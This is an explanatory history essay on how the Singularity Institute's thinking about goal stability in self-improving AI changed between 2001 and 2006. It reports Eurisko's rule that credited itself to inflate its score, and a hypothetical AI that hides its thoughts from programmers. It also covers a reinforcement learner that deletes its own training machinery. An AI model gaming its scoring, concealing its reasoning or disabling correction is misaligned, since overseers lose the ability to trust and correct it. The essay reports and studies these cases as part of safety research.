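# How the Singularity Institute came to demand proof of goal stability in self-modifying AI, 2001 to 2006

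## What was the Singularity Institute trying to build?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American non-profit that set out in 2000 to build the first machine more intelligent than a human, in a way that would benefit humanity. Its members used "the singularity" to mean the use of technology to create an intelligence greater than any human's. The organisation has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

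Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's researcher, expected its AI to improve itself by rewriting its own program. That raised the question of what would keep the AI's goals the same while everything else about it changed. In 2001, Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand its own design and want to keep its goals. By 2005, he was asking for a mathematical proof that the goals would stay the same.

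### An institute with one researcher

Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, founded the Institute with Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky in Atlanta, Georgia, in July 2000. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the day as 27 July, but *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article of the time, gives 22 July. The Institute gave its main purpose on its tax returns as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and according to Timelines Wiki it kept that wording until 2006.

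Before the Institute existed, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote *The Plan to Singularity*, which set 2010 as the target date for a superhuman AI and called 2005 preferable. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, would probably produce weapons that could wipe out the human race. A superhuman AI, if it came first, might be able to prevent that. His first version of the plan called for an open-source project with a new industry around it. After the Institute was founded, he dropped both in favour of a private research team, because he had come to think the job might take fewer resources. He expected the Institute to start with one or two full-time developers.

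It did not get much further than that for several years. Yudkowsky was Research Fellow and sat on the board. The Atkinses funded the fellowship, which provided $24,000 a year and rent-free housing on property they owned, until their own money troubles forced them to stop in November 2002. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) told supporters that he would live on his savings if nobody replaced the Atkinses, and look for a job if the savings ran low. In *SIAI* (2011), an outsider who reviewed the Institute's tax filings found that the research grants from 2002 to 2004 had gone to Yudkowsky.

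Tyler Emerson joined the Singularity Institute in March 2004 as executive director and its second full-time employee. Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, joined in June as its second researcher. Between those two appointments, Emerson (2004) used *The SIAI Voice* to ask donors to match $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The largest gift of the previous two months had been $7,000.

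Volunteers ran the Institute's website, chat meetings and a programming project, and correspondents argued with Yudkowsky on mailing lists. But Yudkowsky, who was 21 when the first appeared, alone wrote the long documents of 2001 and 2002 that laid out how the AI should work. The Institute's view of AI design in these years was therefore largely that of one research fellow, and it changed when he changed his mind.

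### Seed AI and Friendly AI

Yudkowsky called the machine *seed AI*, a term he coined, according to the wiki of LessWrong, a website he later founded. In an April 2001 announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he described it as AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". A word processor with these abilities could open its own program, work out why it was slow to start and write a faster version.

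In recursive self-improvement, an AI repeatedly improves itself, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. A machinist does something similar by using a crude lathe to cut the parts of a more precise one, then using that lathe to make a third. Unlike the lathes, a seed AI has no outside machinist, because the program making the improvements is also the one being improved.

The seed could start well below human intelligence. Yudkowsky cited Eurisko as a precedent, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb and could modify them. In his plan he called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI, or of any AI, and pointed to its results in game-playing and chip design. By 2002 he acknowledged that the reports of those results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated.

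The other half of the project was *Friendly AI*, capitalised to mark a technical term. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined it by behaviour, as an AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, from the stage at which it can make plans in the real world through whatever it later becomes. A robot that looks after an old man well, and continues to do so after becoming far cleverer than he is, would count. The definition leaves open what goes on inside the machine, and Yudkowsky did not mean that programmers should copy the human instinct for friendship.

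Yudkowsky also considered a story that sceptics might tell against any short definition of Friendliness. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and the AI converts the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. He replied that the story works only because everybody who hears it already knows that this is unfriendly behaviour. He thought people make that judgement using complicated machinery in their heads, and that if an AI fully understood that machinery, its designers might not have to settle for a crude rule.

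An AI's *goal system* is the part that holds its aims and ranks possible actions by them. A supergoal is an aim that the AI pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is one that it pursues only for what it leads to. Someone who walks to the shop to buy milk for a child's breakfast wants the child fed, and would skip the walk if there were already milk in the fridge. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where which side of the road to drive on is a violent political issue. Both parties want fewer accidents, but they disagree about whether driving on the right or the left would achieve that. A Friendly traffic controller on that planet would have "fewer accidents" as its supergoal and "send cars to the right" as a subgoal at most, and it would switch sides if the accident figures showed that driving on the left was safer.

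Ranking actions gets harder when their results are uncertain, and the usual tool for this is *expected utility*. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the goals in question. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

By this calculation, a raffle ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning a $50 prize is worth $5, so a buyer who cares only about money should refuse to pay $6 for it.

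### An AI written by hand

Yudkowsky expected people to design the seed AI part by part, as engineers design an engine. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), he argued that no single principle explains intelligence and that a mind is a system of many specialised parts that depend on each other. He thought a mind would stop working altogether without one of its major parts, as a human body does without a heart. He blamed the past failures of AI research on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain everything.

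This left Yudkowsky with a low opinion of neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal connections. He classed them with other stand-alone techniques that had become popular because programmers could use them without first building anything more complicated. He granted that they could be trained on many kinds of problem, but he did not consider them a substitute for intelligence. Enthusiasts had once advertised them as having the same parallel architecture as the human brain. He said that a comparison to an earthworm's brain would have been better, though still wrong.

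Yudkowsky instead proposed a design with five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He argued that a human designer can plan several parts that are useless separately and install them all together. Evolution, which produced the human mind, can't do this because each step has to bring an immediate advantage. He therefore expected a successful project to begin with a crude version of every necessary subsystem, enough to form a "complete but imbecilic mind", and then to use what little intelligence that mind had to help build the rest.

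In this plan, hand design and self-improvement depend on each other. If programmers write each part of an AI for a purpose and record that purpose, the AI can read its own code to learn what each part does and why it is there. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might read code better than people do. Humans have a brain region for vision but none for programs, so he compared the human programmer to a blind painter. An AI could have what he called a "codic cortex", a sense for code as direct as sight.

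In July 2001 the Institute launched Flare, a new programming language with features meant to suit seed AI, and chose Dmitriy Myshkin to lead the project. According to the *Yudkowsky* blog copy, it quietly shelved Flare less than a year later, after deciding that inventing a language showed ignorance of the theory the problem required.

Readable code would not have guaranteed that the programmers understood the AI. The Institute spoke of teaching the seed AI as well as designing it, so some of what the AI knew and valued would have come from experience rather than from its programmers' code. A program can also do something its author never intended even when every line is clear. Still, the expectation of readable code matters, because both the hope that an AI would understand itself and the later hope of proving things about it depended on there being a design to read.

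### Keeping the aims in place

A seed AI can rewrite anything in itself, including its goal system, so it could change its goals by accident, without any malice or rebellion. Suppose that the traffic controller rewrites its planning code to run faster and accidentally stores "send cars to the right" as a supergoal. It will then send cars to the right however many accidents happen. Worse, it will judge its next rewrite by the new supergoal, so it has lost the standard by which it might have recognised the mistake.

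The programmers also couldn't count on correcting the fault from outside. Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it might work for a while and would then fail completely. He also thought it cautious to assume that nobody can control an AI by force. Whatever keeps the AI's goals in place must therefore work inside the AI and survive every change it makes to itself. In 2001 he looked for this safeguard in the AI's own preferences, since a rewrite that would change its goals is undesirable according to its current goals.

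Keeping an AI's target fixed is a separate task from choosing a good one. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on what a Friendly AI should aim at, includes both kinds of failure in a list of ways to go wrong. A designer might build a self-modifying system with no unchanging target, or build one that holds its target with near-certainty but lack the technical understanding to pick a target that does what the designer thinks it does.

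In May 2004 Emerson said the Institute's policy was not to start any project with a major potential for existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival or future) until it had proof that the net result would be good for everyone. "Proof" here may have meant only very strong evidence. He reported that the AI's design was nearly complete, but that the theory of Friendliness still needed a great deal of work.

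Yudkowsky soon gave it a stricter sense. In *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) called for an invariant, a precisely stated property that stays true at every step of a process, and for a proof that a self-improving AI would obey it. The relevant kind is a *formal proof*, a derivation from stated axioms by fixed rules, in which a computer can check each step. A modest example is a solved sudoku with a note beside every digit naming the rule that forces it, which a person with no talent for puzzles could check square by square. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already combined formal proof and expected utility in the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

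### Timeline

- **2001:** Yudkowsky publishes *General Intelligence and Seed AI* and *Creating Friendly AI*.
- **2002:** Yudkowsky releases *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*.
- **Late 2002:** Yudkowsky begins to lose confidence in his 2001 approach.
- **September 2003:** Schmidhuber publishes the Gödel machine.
- **May 2004:** The Institute releases *Collective Volition*, later renamed *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.
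- **October 2004:** Yudkowsky raises "a difficulty with AI reflectivity" on the SL4 mailing list.
- **January 2005:** Yudkowsky posts *Technical definitions of FAI*.
- **August 2006:** Yudkowsky completes a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*.

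## How was a seed AI meant to improve itself and keep its goals in 2001?

Yudkowsky laid out his design in three long documents. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) covered how to build the AI, and *Creating Friendly AI* covered how to make it benevolent. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* reworked the theory for an academic book in 2002 and ended with a part on self-improvement. The AI would improve itself and keep its goals by using *heuristic self-understanding*, a fallible, insight-based grasp of what each of its parts does and why.

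### From blind tinkering to self-understanding

*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), sent to the SL4 mailing list in August, described three stages of development. In the first, programmers would work towards general intelligence while the AI changed itself without understanding what it was doing. Rules of thumb would improve other rules of thumb in the background, as they had in Eurisko. In the second, the AI would use its new intelligence to study its own design, and would eventually rewrite itself in machine code, the instructions that a processor runs directly. In the third, its design skill would reach human level, and the programmers' work would become more like teaching.

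Programmers would start by writing a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, then delete it and see whether the AI could form it again. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI with a handful of such abilities could learn tic-tac-toe.

The AI would study its own design with its codic cortex, a sense for code. Yudkowsky had explained how it might work in a mailing-list message, *What is a codic cortex?* (2000). A person reads a tic-tac-toe program line by line to work out what it does. If the program is long, the reader loses track and starts reasoning from what the code is supposed to do, which may not be what it does. An AI with a codic cortex would take in as much of the program at once as its working memory allowed. One way to build this sense would be to run every line on a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, to get a statistical picture of its behaviour. The AI would then notice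 a missing safety check as directly as a person sees the edge of a knife. The codic cortex would only perceive code, so the rest of the mind would have to form ideas about the code and write it.

That division of labour leaves room for an objection made in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*. Computers are already better than people at the bookkeeping side of programming, it argues, but the hard part is inventing new concepts and understanding whatever the program has to deal with. To improve its own code significantly, an AI would have to outdo many of the world's cleverest specialists, each of whom has spent a career on one technique. This counts against Yudkowsky's hope that an AI with a codic cortex might beat people at programming before it matched them in general intelligence, but less against his plan for the early stages, when the AI would mostly do the bookkeeping.

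### Replacing a sorting routine

Yudkowsky expected a young AI to start by improving small parts of itself, using simple measures of performance that the programmers supplied. A weak intelligence can understand only small pieces of any complicated system, including its own program. The AI could still be useful because it would not get bored with fine adjustments as people do.

He then described four levels at which an AI might understand its code. Suppose an AI has a memory module holding 1,000 past cases. When a new problem comes up, the module scores every case for relevance, sorts the cases by score and passes the top ten to the part of the AI that makes plans. The programmers gave it a slow sorting routine, which may have to compare every case with every other, making nearly 500,000 comparisons.

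- **First level:** The AI can change code without changing the method. It tidies up the instructions so that each comparison runs a little faster, much as an optimising compiler does when it translates a program for the processor.
- **Second level:** The AI has simple beliefs about what code is for. It knows that the routine exists to put things in order, so it switches to a method that merges short sorted lists into longer ones. This takes about 10,000 comparisons.
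- **Third level:** The AI can connect a method to a simple measure of usefulness, such as how fast the right memory comes up. It notices that the module uses only ten cases and stops sorting the rest. Going through the list once and keeping the best ten so far usually takes fewer than 2,000 comparisons.
- **Fourth level:** The AI understands how the module contributes to its intelligence as a whole. It finds that the ten most relevant cases are often near-copies of each other and that its plans are better when the cases differ, so it redesigns the module to pick a varied set.

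The early changes are easy to check. The new sorting routine must produce the same order as the old one in less time, which can be tested by timing both and comparing the two lists. There is no such simple test for whether a varied set of memories is better, because that depends on how the planner uses them and what the AI is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky warned that even if an AI could invent a new method at the third or fourth level, the method might not be an improvement.

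### Thinking compared with blind evolution

Many AI researchers hoped to evolve intelligent programs by making random changes and keeping whatever scored best. Yudkowsky thought this a poor method for an AI that could think at all. He described natural evolution as design and testing with the intelligence set to zero. Evolution also has to test whole organisms, while an engineer can test one part at a time. Evolution can't, for example, try ten livers in one body and keep the best.

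Yudkowsky illustrated the choice with an AI that has 1,000 units of computing power and uses 10 to test each proposed change. It could spend 990 units thinking up a single change and 10 testing it. It could also try ten changes with 90 units of thought behind each, fifty with 10 units each, or a hundred random changes without any thought. He did not calculate which would work best, but he argued that careful thought is more worthwhile when the part being changed is larger, because larger parts take more computing power to test. Random changes might still be worth trying on something as small as a sorting function.

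He also thought evolution was dangerous. If programmers bred AIs by their results at chess, the process would keep the traits that win chess games and gradually lose everything else, including any concern for people, since chess doesn't test for it. More intelligent screening of the changes might help, but he still considered evolution substantially less safe than an AI improving itself. He acknowledged that not everyone shared his low opinion of evolution. He worried that evolutionary projects might have ten times the money and hardware of their rivals, which could be enough for them to succeed first.

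### Weak and strong self-improvement

Evolution and human culture have both sped up over time, but Yudkowsky called them only *weakly* self-improving. In each, a process of roughly constant power works on a growing store of material. Human knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, for example, but the brains that do the learning have hardly changed. A seed AI would be *strongly* self-improving, because its improvements would also improve the process that makes them. Evolution and culture are therefore a poor guide to how fast a seed AI would improve.

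In the example above, an AI that uses its better memory to play chess only gets better at chess. If it also uses that memory to recall which earlier changes to its code worked, the better memory may help it improve the memory module again.

In February 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested a finer division on SL4, with three kinds of mind. The first learns new ways of learning on a fixed brain, the second could adjust its neurons, and the third could rebuild its brain molecule by molecule. Replying in *Re: Seed AI milestones* (2002), Yudkowsky counted the first as weak self-improvement and the other two as strong. He thought the second differed from the third roughly as changing a mind's contents differs from changing its source code.

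Strong self-improvement might not be fast. An AI with a fixed set of tricks would apply them all and then stop, as an optimising compiler does. A slightly better one might keep finding improvements but need exponentially more computing power for each. Yudkowsky compared the process to a ladder, which an AI can keep climbing only if each rung lets it see enough new improvements to reach the next. He said nobody knew where on the ladder this would begin, or how quickly the AI would improve from there. Until then, the programmers would do most of the work. He described recursive self-improvement as a consequence of building a seed AI, and warned against treating it as a shortcut to building one.

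Yudkowsky used "hard takeoff" to mean a rise well past human intelligence without significant further help from people. In *Milestones for GISAI*, he thought this would probably happen after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence, but he wanted the programmers to allow for it starting in the first or second stage. To keep the AI safe, the structure of Friendliness therefore had to be complete before the AI rewrote itself in machine code or became noticeably creative in modelling itself.

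### A lesson from Eurisko

Eurisko had already shown how a self-modifying program could subvert its own goals. It gave each of its rules a score for usefulness, and one new rule quickly rose almost to the maximum of 999. Lenat's team was excited until they found that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery. Because the rules could reach all of Eurisko's code, they could also reach any safeguard. Lenat solved the problem by keeping a small part of the code that the rest of the program could not modify.

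In another incident, Eurisko produced a rule that all machine-made rules were bad and should be deleted. That rule happened to be among the first Eurisko deleted, which ended the problem.

Yudkowsky called this the oldest problem in Friendly AI. He agreed that sealing off the goal system would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but he did not think it would last. He wanted the AI to treat any change that explicitly mentioned its goal system as a possible problem, and to leave the goal system alone if it could not foresee the results. At first this would work much like Lenat's barrier, but the AI would hold back because it knew that such changes were likely to do harm, and it could make exceptions once it became good enough at predicting their effects.

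Yudkowsky rejected the idea that a subgoal might take over the AI by promoting itself. Suppose an AI estimates that a plan has a 90% chance of serving its supergoal. It could overwrite the figure with 100%, which would give the plan more time and resources. But the AI as a whole decides whether to overwrite the figure. If it looks far enough ahead, it will see that the false figure takes resources from better plans, so the change is bad by the AI's own standards.

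### Predictability and its limits

Isaac Asimov's robot stories feature Three Laws built so deeply into a robot's brain that removing one would wreck the machine. Yudkowsky called this a pipe dream. He thought most proposals for controlling AI had the same flaw, because they relied on a special goal system that designers could be sure would never enter certain states. He called this "programmatic-type predictability" and said a self-modifying AI could not have it. Such an AI would be at least as free as its thoughts, and nobody can program thoughts the way they program code. People can easily form unfriendly sentences in any human language, so kind people are kind for some reason other than the limits of their language.

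This is close to a rejection of the kind of proof that Yudkowsky was asking for by 2005. In 2001 he was criticizing constraints on an AI that might otherwise want to escape them, while the later proof was supposed to cover what the AI itself would choose. But both require the designers to know in advance that certain things will never happen, and in 2001 he did not think they could know that about a mind able to rewrite itself. He was also not inclined to look to mathematics for help, and mentioned in passing elsewhere in the same document that he usually distrusted it.

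He also had a practical objection to imposing rules that the AI has no reason to want. The programmer must then protect each rule from the AI, and may need a further rule to protect that protection. Every gain in the AI's intelligence becomes a threat. He called this the "Adversarial Swamp", and thought programmers could avoid it only by building an AI that wanted to be Friendly in the first place.

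### Features the AI would have produced itself

If someone replaces the AI's fast sorting routine from the earlier example with the original slow one, the AI will restore the fast one as soon as it notices. If someone also deletes its memory of the fast routine, the AI will eventually invent a fast one again, because it still has a use for one. This is true whether the programmer or the AI first thought of the routine.

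Yudkowsky wanted every feature of a Friendly AI to have a property he called *self-production*, and he held that any subgoal without it was unstable. To last through many rounds of rewriting, a feature had to appear in the AI's model of itself, along with a reason why it served the AI's goals. Otherwise the AI might remove it as useless code. In a young AI, the reason could be just "the programmers say this is a good idea", provided the AI could later find a better one.

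Yudkowsky's example of a feature that would fail the test was code that makes the AI believe the sky is green whatever its cameras record. A young AI would believe it, but an older one, able to think about where its beliefs come from, would find the oddity and remove it. It would also remove a safety rule based on a false reason, so Yudkowsky told programmers not to use hacks.

The AI's original code was to have no special authority. Yudkowsky said that writing a craving for ice cream into the source code should have no more effect than typing a message to the AI that it ought to crave ice cream. Either way, the AI learns what a programmer thinks it should want, and programming that opinion into the AI makes it no better a reason to eat ice cream than typing it.

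He applied this even to supergoals. The AI would treat them as evidence of what the programmers believed was right, and the programmers could be mistaken. He listed "preserving the current supergoal content" among the aims that a Friendly AI should avoid, because an AI with that aim could never correct an error in what the programmers had told it. Goal stability in 2001 therefore meant that the AI was supposed to stay faithful to whatever the programmers had been trying to describe, and to revise the description as its understanding improved.

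The comparison with sorting is less convincing when the supergoals themselves are damaged. An AI's goals give it a reason to reinvent a fast sorting routine, and it can time the routine to check that it is fast. But it has to judge damage to its supergoals using the damaged goals. Yudkowsky recognized this circularity and thought that some of it might be unavoidable, since the goal system as a whole has to approve of itself. He hoped that if the AI wanted at its core to be Friendly, that would be enough for it to correct any number of errors nearer the surface. But a consistently unfriendly goal system would also approve of itself, so self-approval would not show that the core was sound.

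### One will between programmer and AI

If an AI can remove anything it does not want, its safeguards will last only if it consents to them. Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to consent, because he did not expect it to be biased in its own favour. When John Doe says that his philosophy is "look out for John Doe", Sally Smith hears advice to look out for Sally Smith. People make this substitution automatically, but Yudkowsky thought that an AI would not unless somebody built the habit in, so it could think about itself as it would about anyone else.

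If a young Friendly AI were asked whether to trust a second AI much like itself, it would presumably answer that the other AI is new and untested, so some safeguards would be wise. It should then reach the same conclusion about itself. The AI and its programmers want the same result and agree on safeguards for the same reasons. Yudkowsky called this *unity of will*.

One such safeguard was a rule against hiding anything from the programmers, who need to see what the AI is thinking to correct it. The AI might imagine a future version of itself that believes it has a good reason to hide its thoughts. That future AI might be right, because the programmers are about to make a terrible mistake, or it might have gone wrong. Yudkowsky thought the second possibility was both more likely and more disastrous.

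He gave no figures, but made-up ones can illustrate the reasoning. If the AI goes wrong in one case out of a hundred, the programmers make such a mistake in one out of a thousand, and the AI wants to hide its thoughts in all of these cases, then the AI is at fault in about ten out of eleven of them. The present AI therefore has a reason to help build a record of its thoughts that no later version can alter. If somebody deleted the rule against hiding, an AI that understood this reasoning could derive it again.

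The AI and its programmers might still disagree. Yudkowsky expected cooperation to be valuable enough to outweigh small differences, and he expected larger ones to shrink as both sides learned more. Two observers may disagree about whether the sky is sea-green or turquoise, but a better look will bring them closer together. It is much less clear whether values converge in the same way, and he treated that as a separate design problem. He wanted a young AI to complain as much as it could and then follow human decisions, even when it suspected a catastrophic mistake, because he thought it would be wrong more often than the humans at that age.

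### Wisdom tournaments

Yudkowsky worried that an AI which had always been Friendly might be untested. He thought humans had developed science partly because they are so prone to error, and moral philosophy partly because they are selfish. He had gone through several "philosophy-breakers", discoveries that overturned everything he believed about right and wrong, and thought he had remained altruistic. He wanted evidence that a Friendly AI would be even more likely to cope with such discoveries than he was.

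He proposed the *wisdom tournament*, in which an AI solves a problem normally, then imagines facing it without the knowledge or safeguards that helped, and checks whether it would still have got the right answer. If not, it looks for a general method that would have worked and that it could realistically have had at the time, rather than a special rule written with the answer in mind.

In the most severe version, the imagined AI runs on faulty hardware and has random changes in its software. It has false information about facts and ethics, faces situations in which bad means seem to serve good ends, and has an instinct to kill. Yudkowsky would have considered an AI superbly built if it stayed Friendly through all this.

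But running the altered AI as a separate program could create a real hostile AI, and he admitted he was not sure how to avoid this. His best idea was a "shadowself", a set of imagined thoughts that the real AI would watch and could stop at any moment. He wanted one layer of protection that could handle problems twice as bad as expected, and a second that could handle problems ten times as bad. If the first layer ever failed, the AI should give up the tournaments, perhaps permanently.

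The tournaments were a serious attempt to find flaws the designers had not thought of, but they could not independently check the AI's judgement. The AI had to predict correctly what its altered self would think and do, and to recognise a good answer. If its judgement was faulty, the fault could also affect the test.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for goal stability in *Creating Friendly AI* can be set out as follows:

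1. The AI chooses actions by predicting how well their results will fulfil its current supergoals.
2. Changing its own code is an action, so the AI chooses changes to its code in the same way.
3. The AI knows that its future actions will depend on its goal system.
4. It can therefore predict that giving itself unfriendly goals would probably lead to unfriendly events.
5. Its current supergoals are Friendly and count those events as bad, so it will not make the change.

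If the same reasoning applies to every new version, a Friendly AI will produce a Friendly successor, which will produce another, and so on.

The first premise describes how the AI should work, and a bug could make it false. The second and third are reasonable for an AI that understands what it is. Most of the difficulty is in the fourth, which covers only changes that the AI can see are unfriendly, so it offers no protection against a harmful change that the AI believes is safe.

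Suppose the AI finds that records of accidents rarely help with its programming work and redesigns its memory module so that it seldom retrieves them. Its goal that nobody gets hurt is unchanged, but it is now worse at foreseeing how people might get hurt. It will therefore approve some dangerous actions, and it will judge the next rewrite with poorer foresight than the last. A check on changes that mention the goal system would miss this, because the memory module is not part of the goal system.

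Yudkowsky accepted that the AI might make mistakes. He noted that any error affecting its decisions about its own goal system could cause a catastrophic failure, and he wanted the AI to make those decisions consciously and look a very long way ahead. He expected honest mistakes to appear in minor matters before they did serious harm, to become rarer as the AI grew smarter, and to be fixable by later versions.

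Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the mistakes become rarer. Suppose each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently damaging the goals. The chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites without such damage is then 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If the danger instead halves with every rewrite, the total chance of failure never exceeds 1/1,000 + 1/2,000 + 1/4,000 and so on, or 1 in 500. Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect something like the second case, but he did not show that the danger would fall fast enough. His reasons also apply only while the goals are sound, because an AI with damaged goals might use its extra intelligence to protect the damage.

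In 2001, Yudkowsky offered no way to check a rewrite other than the AI's own judgement, and he thought it was right to rely on that. The Gödel machine would later replace this judgement with a proof.

### The exchange of May 2002

Yudkowsky had himself raised a related problem before writing the design documents. In *Frontiers of Friendly AI* (2000), he considered a seed AI that treats everything it does, from chess to rewriting its code, as a subgoal of Friendliness. He worried about what would happen if those subgoals grew more elaborate while the Friendliness supergoal did not.

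The question came up again in 2002, in an SL4 message about Novamente, an AI that Goertzel's group was designing. *Novamente goal system* describes how to put Friendliness at the centre of such an AI. The programmers would keep the goal of maximising Friendliness constantly active and encourage the AI to treat its other goals as special cases of it. The message then identifies whether the Friendliness goal would stay stable when the AI modified itself as a "major weak point" in Yudkowsky's argument.

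Goertzel put the objection more broadly in a discussion of supergoal stability that May. *Creating Friendly AI* opened with his praise for it as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. But he thought that predicting the stability of any complex system from first principles was very hard and that people's intuitions about it were probably wrong. "All we are giving are heuristic arguments", he wrote. He meant that everyone's arguments, including his own, were plausible reasoning with nothing firmer behind it. He compared them to what people had believed about the weather before Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. Even with that work, he added, nobody could predict in detail how stable a particular weather system would be.

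In *Re: supergoal stability*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied on 3 May that this was the wrong way to look at a Friendly AI. Unlike the weather, a Friendly AI would be a mind that made choices and tried to improve itself. Someone who saw only random drift would miss the forces that prevented it, and would not be able to build such an AI. If the finished AI looked like a complicated system following its own dynamics rather than a mind that understood philosophy, its makers had "screwed up the job completely".

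Yudkowsky was right that a system that corrects itself can be far more stable than one that doesn't. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature even though the air moves chaotically. But engineers can also work out when a thermostat will overshoot and make the temperature swing, by treating the thermostat and the room as a dynamical system. Describing the AI as a mind that makes choices did not settle whether its corrections would keep its goals in place or gradually move them. Yudkowsky offered no calculation or experiment to settle this, so Goertzel's description of the arguments as heuristic still applied.

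Goertzel did not ask for a proof either. He expected the real study of goal stability to begin once researchers could experiment on AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky's plan left less room to wait for such experiments, because he wanted the structure of Friendliness in place before the AI began making creative changes to its own design.

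## Why did the Institute lose confidence in its 2001 approach?

In May 2002, Yudkowsky was still defending the design in *Creating Friendly AI*. By May 2004, he wanted an AI that would obey an invariant with deductive certainty. He explained his reasons in 2008 in a series of autobiographical essays for the blog Overcoming Bias. Some of those reasons support a demand for proof, but others support only caution or delay.

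### Looking back at the 1997 design

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated the break to late 2002, when he realised what his 1997 AI proposals would have done. He wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that the 1997 AI would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into tools that help with almost any goal, such as computers and stored energy, but would have had nothing to use them for.

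The design Yudkowsky called fatal was older than *Creating Friendly AI*. He wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that at sixteen he decided he only had to build a powerful self-improving process and send it on its way, and that he didn't admit the mistake until he was twenty. He then asked what would happen if the programmers got the AI's goals wrong, which became a central concern of the 2001 design. By 2004 he thought his first attempt at an answer was "not even close" to right, though he could still see the foundations of his newer theory in it.

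The date of this change is uncertain. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that he was unsure of the order of events or even the year, that he could hardly bear to reread his old writing, and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. One reader commented that most of this had happened about a year earlier than he remembered. Messages from the time suggest that the change took longer to show. On 12 December 2002, Yudkowsky was still pointing Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to *Creating Friendly AI* and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* as models for a Friendly seed AI.

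Five months later, Yudkowsky was less satisfied. Hibbard had complained that *Creating Friendly AI* gave no rigorous standards for words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", and left the programmers or the AI to decide what they meant. Yudkowsky agreed that the document was "confessedly incomplete". He said a working theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information from the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. These messages are consistent with either a sudden change of mind that he was slow to make public or a gradual one that he later remembered as a single moment. Outsiders may not have noticed any change. In February 2004, *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) still described Yudkowsky's approach in the vocabulary of the 2001 design.

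The discovery about the 1997 design is a weak argument for proving goal stability, because such a proof would only have guaranteed that the AI kept making useless tools.

Yudkowsky described a similar case in his December message to Hibbard. Hibbard wanted AIs that learned from human happiness, which would reinforce whatever behaviour had produced it. Yudkowsky replied that a simple AI of this kind would freeze its goals as soon as it could modify itself. Reinforcement would change the AI's goals, but the AI would judge every action by its current goals. It would therefore treat the reinforcement machinery as harmful and delete it. Its goals would then be perfectly stable, but only partly learned. He concluded that a Friendly AI had to be stable "even given full self-modification", but he did not ask for a proof of this. Like the discovery about the 1997 design, the example is a reason to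 work out what a design would do before building it.

### A process that steers the future

In 2002 Yudkowsky was writing about how evolution had produced human intelligence, and he thought of blind evolution and intelligent foresight as opposites. Emil Gilliam, a correspondent, pointed out that Yudkowsky's plan for an AI looked much like his account of the human mind. Yudkowsky answered that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" would probably be too hard for engineers to build, because they wouldn't understand it. By 2008 he considered this a poor excuse. He wrote that people suppose a flying machine needs feathers when they don't understand flight, and that understanding it lets them build one in almost any shape.

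Yudkowsky admitted with some embarrassment that a science-fiction story he never finished had changed his view. It involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome to happen. If C has to happen, then B, which leads to C, has to happen, and so does A, which leads to B. The effect produced its outcome without thinking or evolving. Yudkowsky now had three examples, thinking, evolution and this effect, and he saw that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an *optimization process*.

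*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more familiar example. Jumbling a car's parts at random would almost certainly not produce a vehicle, let alone one as good as the original. Working cars are a tiny target among the possible arrangements of the parts, and on this view a mind's power is its ability to hit such targets.

An AI of this sort needs a model that predicts the results of its actions and a utility function that ranks those results. An AI with the same model but a different utility function will pursue different results. In 2001, Yudkowsky had recommended Friendliness partly as a precaution, since he did not know whether a superintelligence could devote itself to turning everything into paperclips, but he now thought that it could.

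The new picture also made him distrust some of the language he had been using, such as talk of an AI realising that its goals are not what its programmers meant. The 2001 design depended on the AI being able to do something of the kind. But a process that steers towards paperclips will keep doing so, whatever its programmers meant, unless they have built in some way for their intentions to affect its actions.

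This gave Yudkowsky a property that someone might be able to prove, which is that a new version of an AI ranks possible futures by the same rule as the old one. It is harder to see how anyone could prove that an AI is still kind. The picture also makes small errors more serious, because a powerful process will steer just as effectively towards a slightly wrong target. But it does not show that proof is the only way to keep the target fixed.

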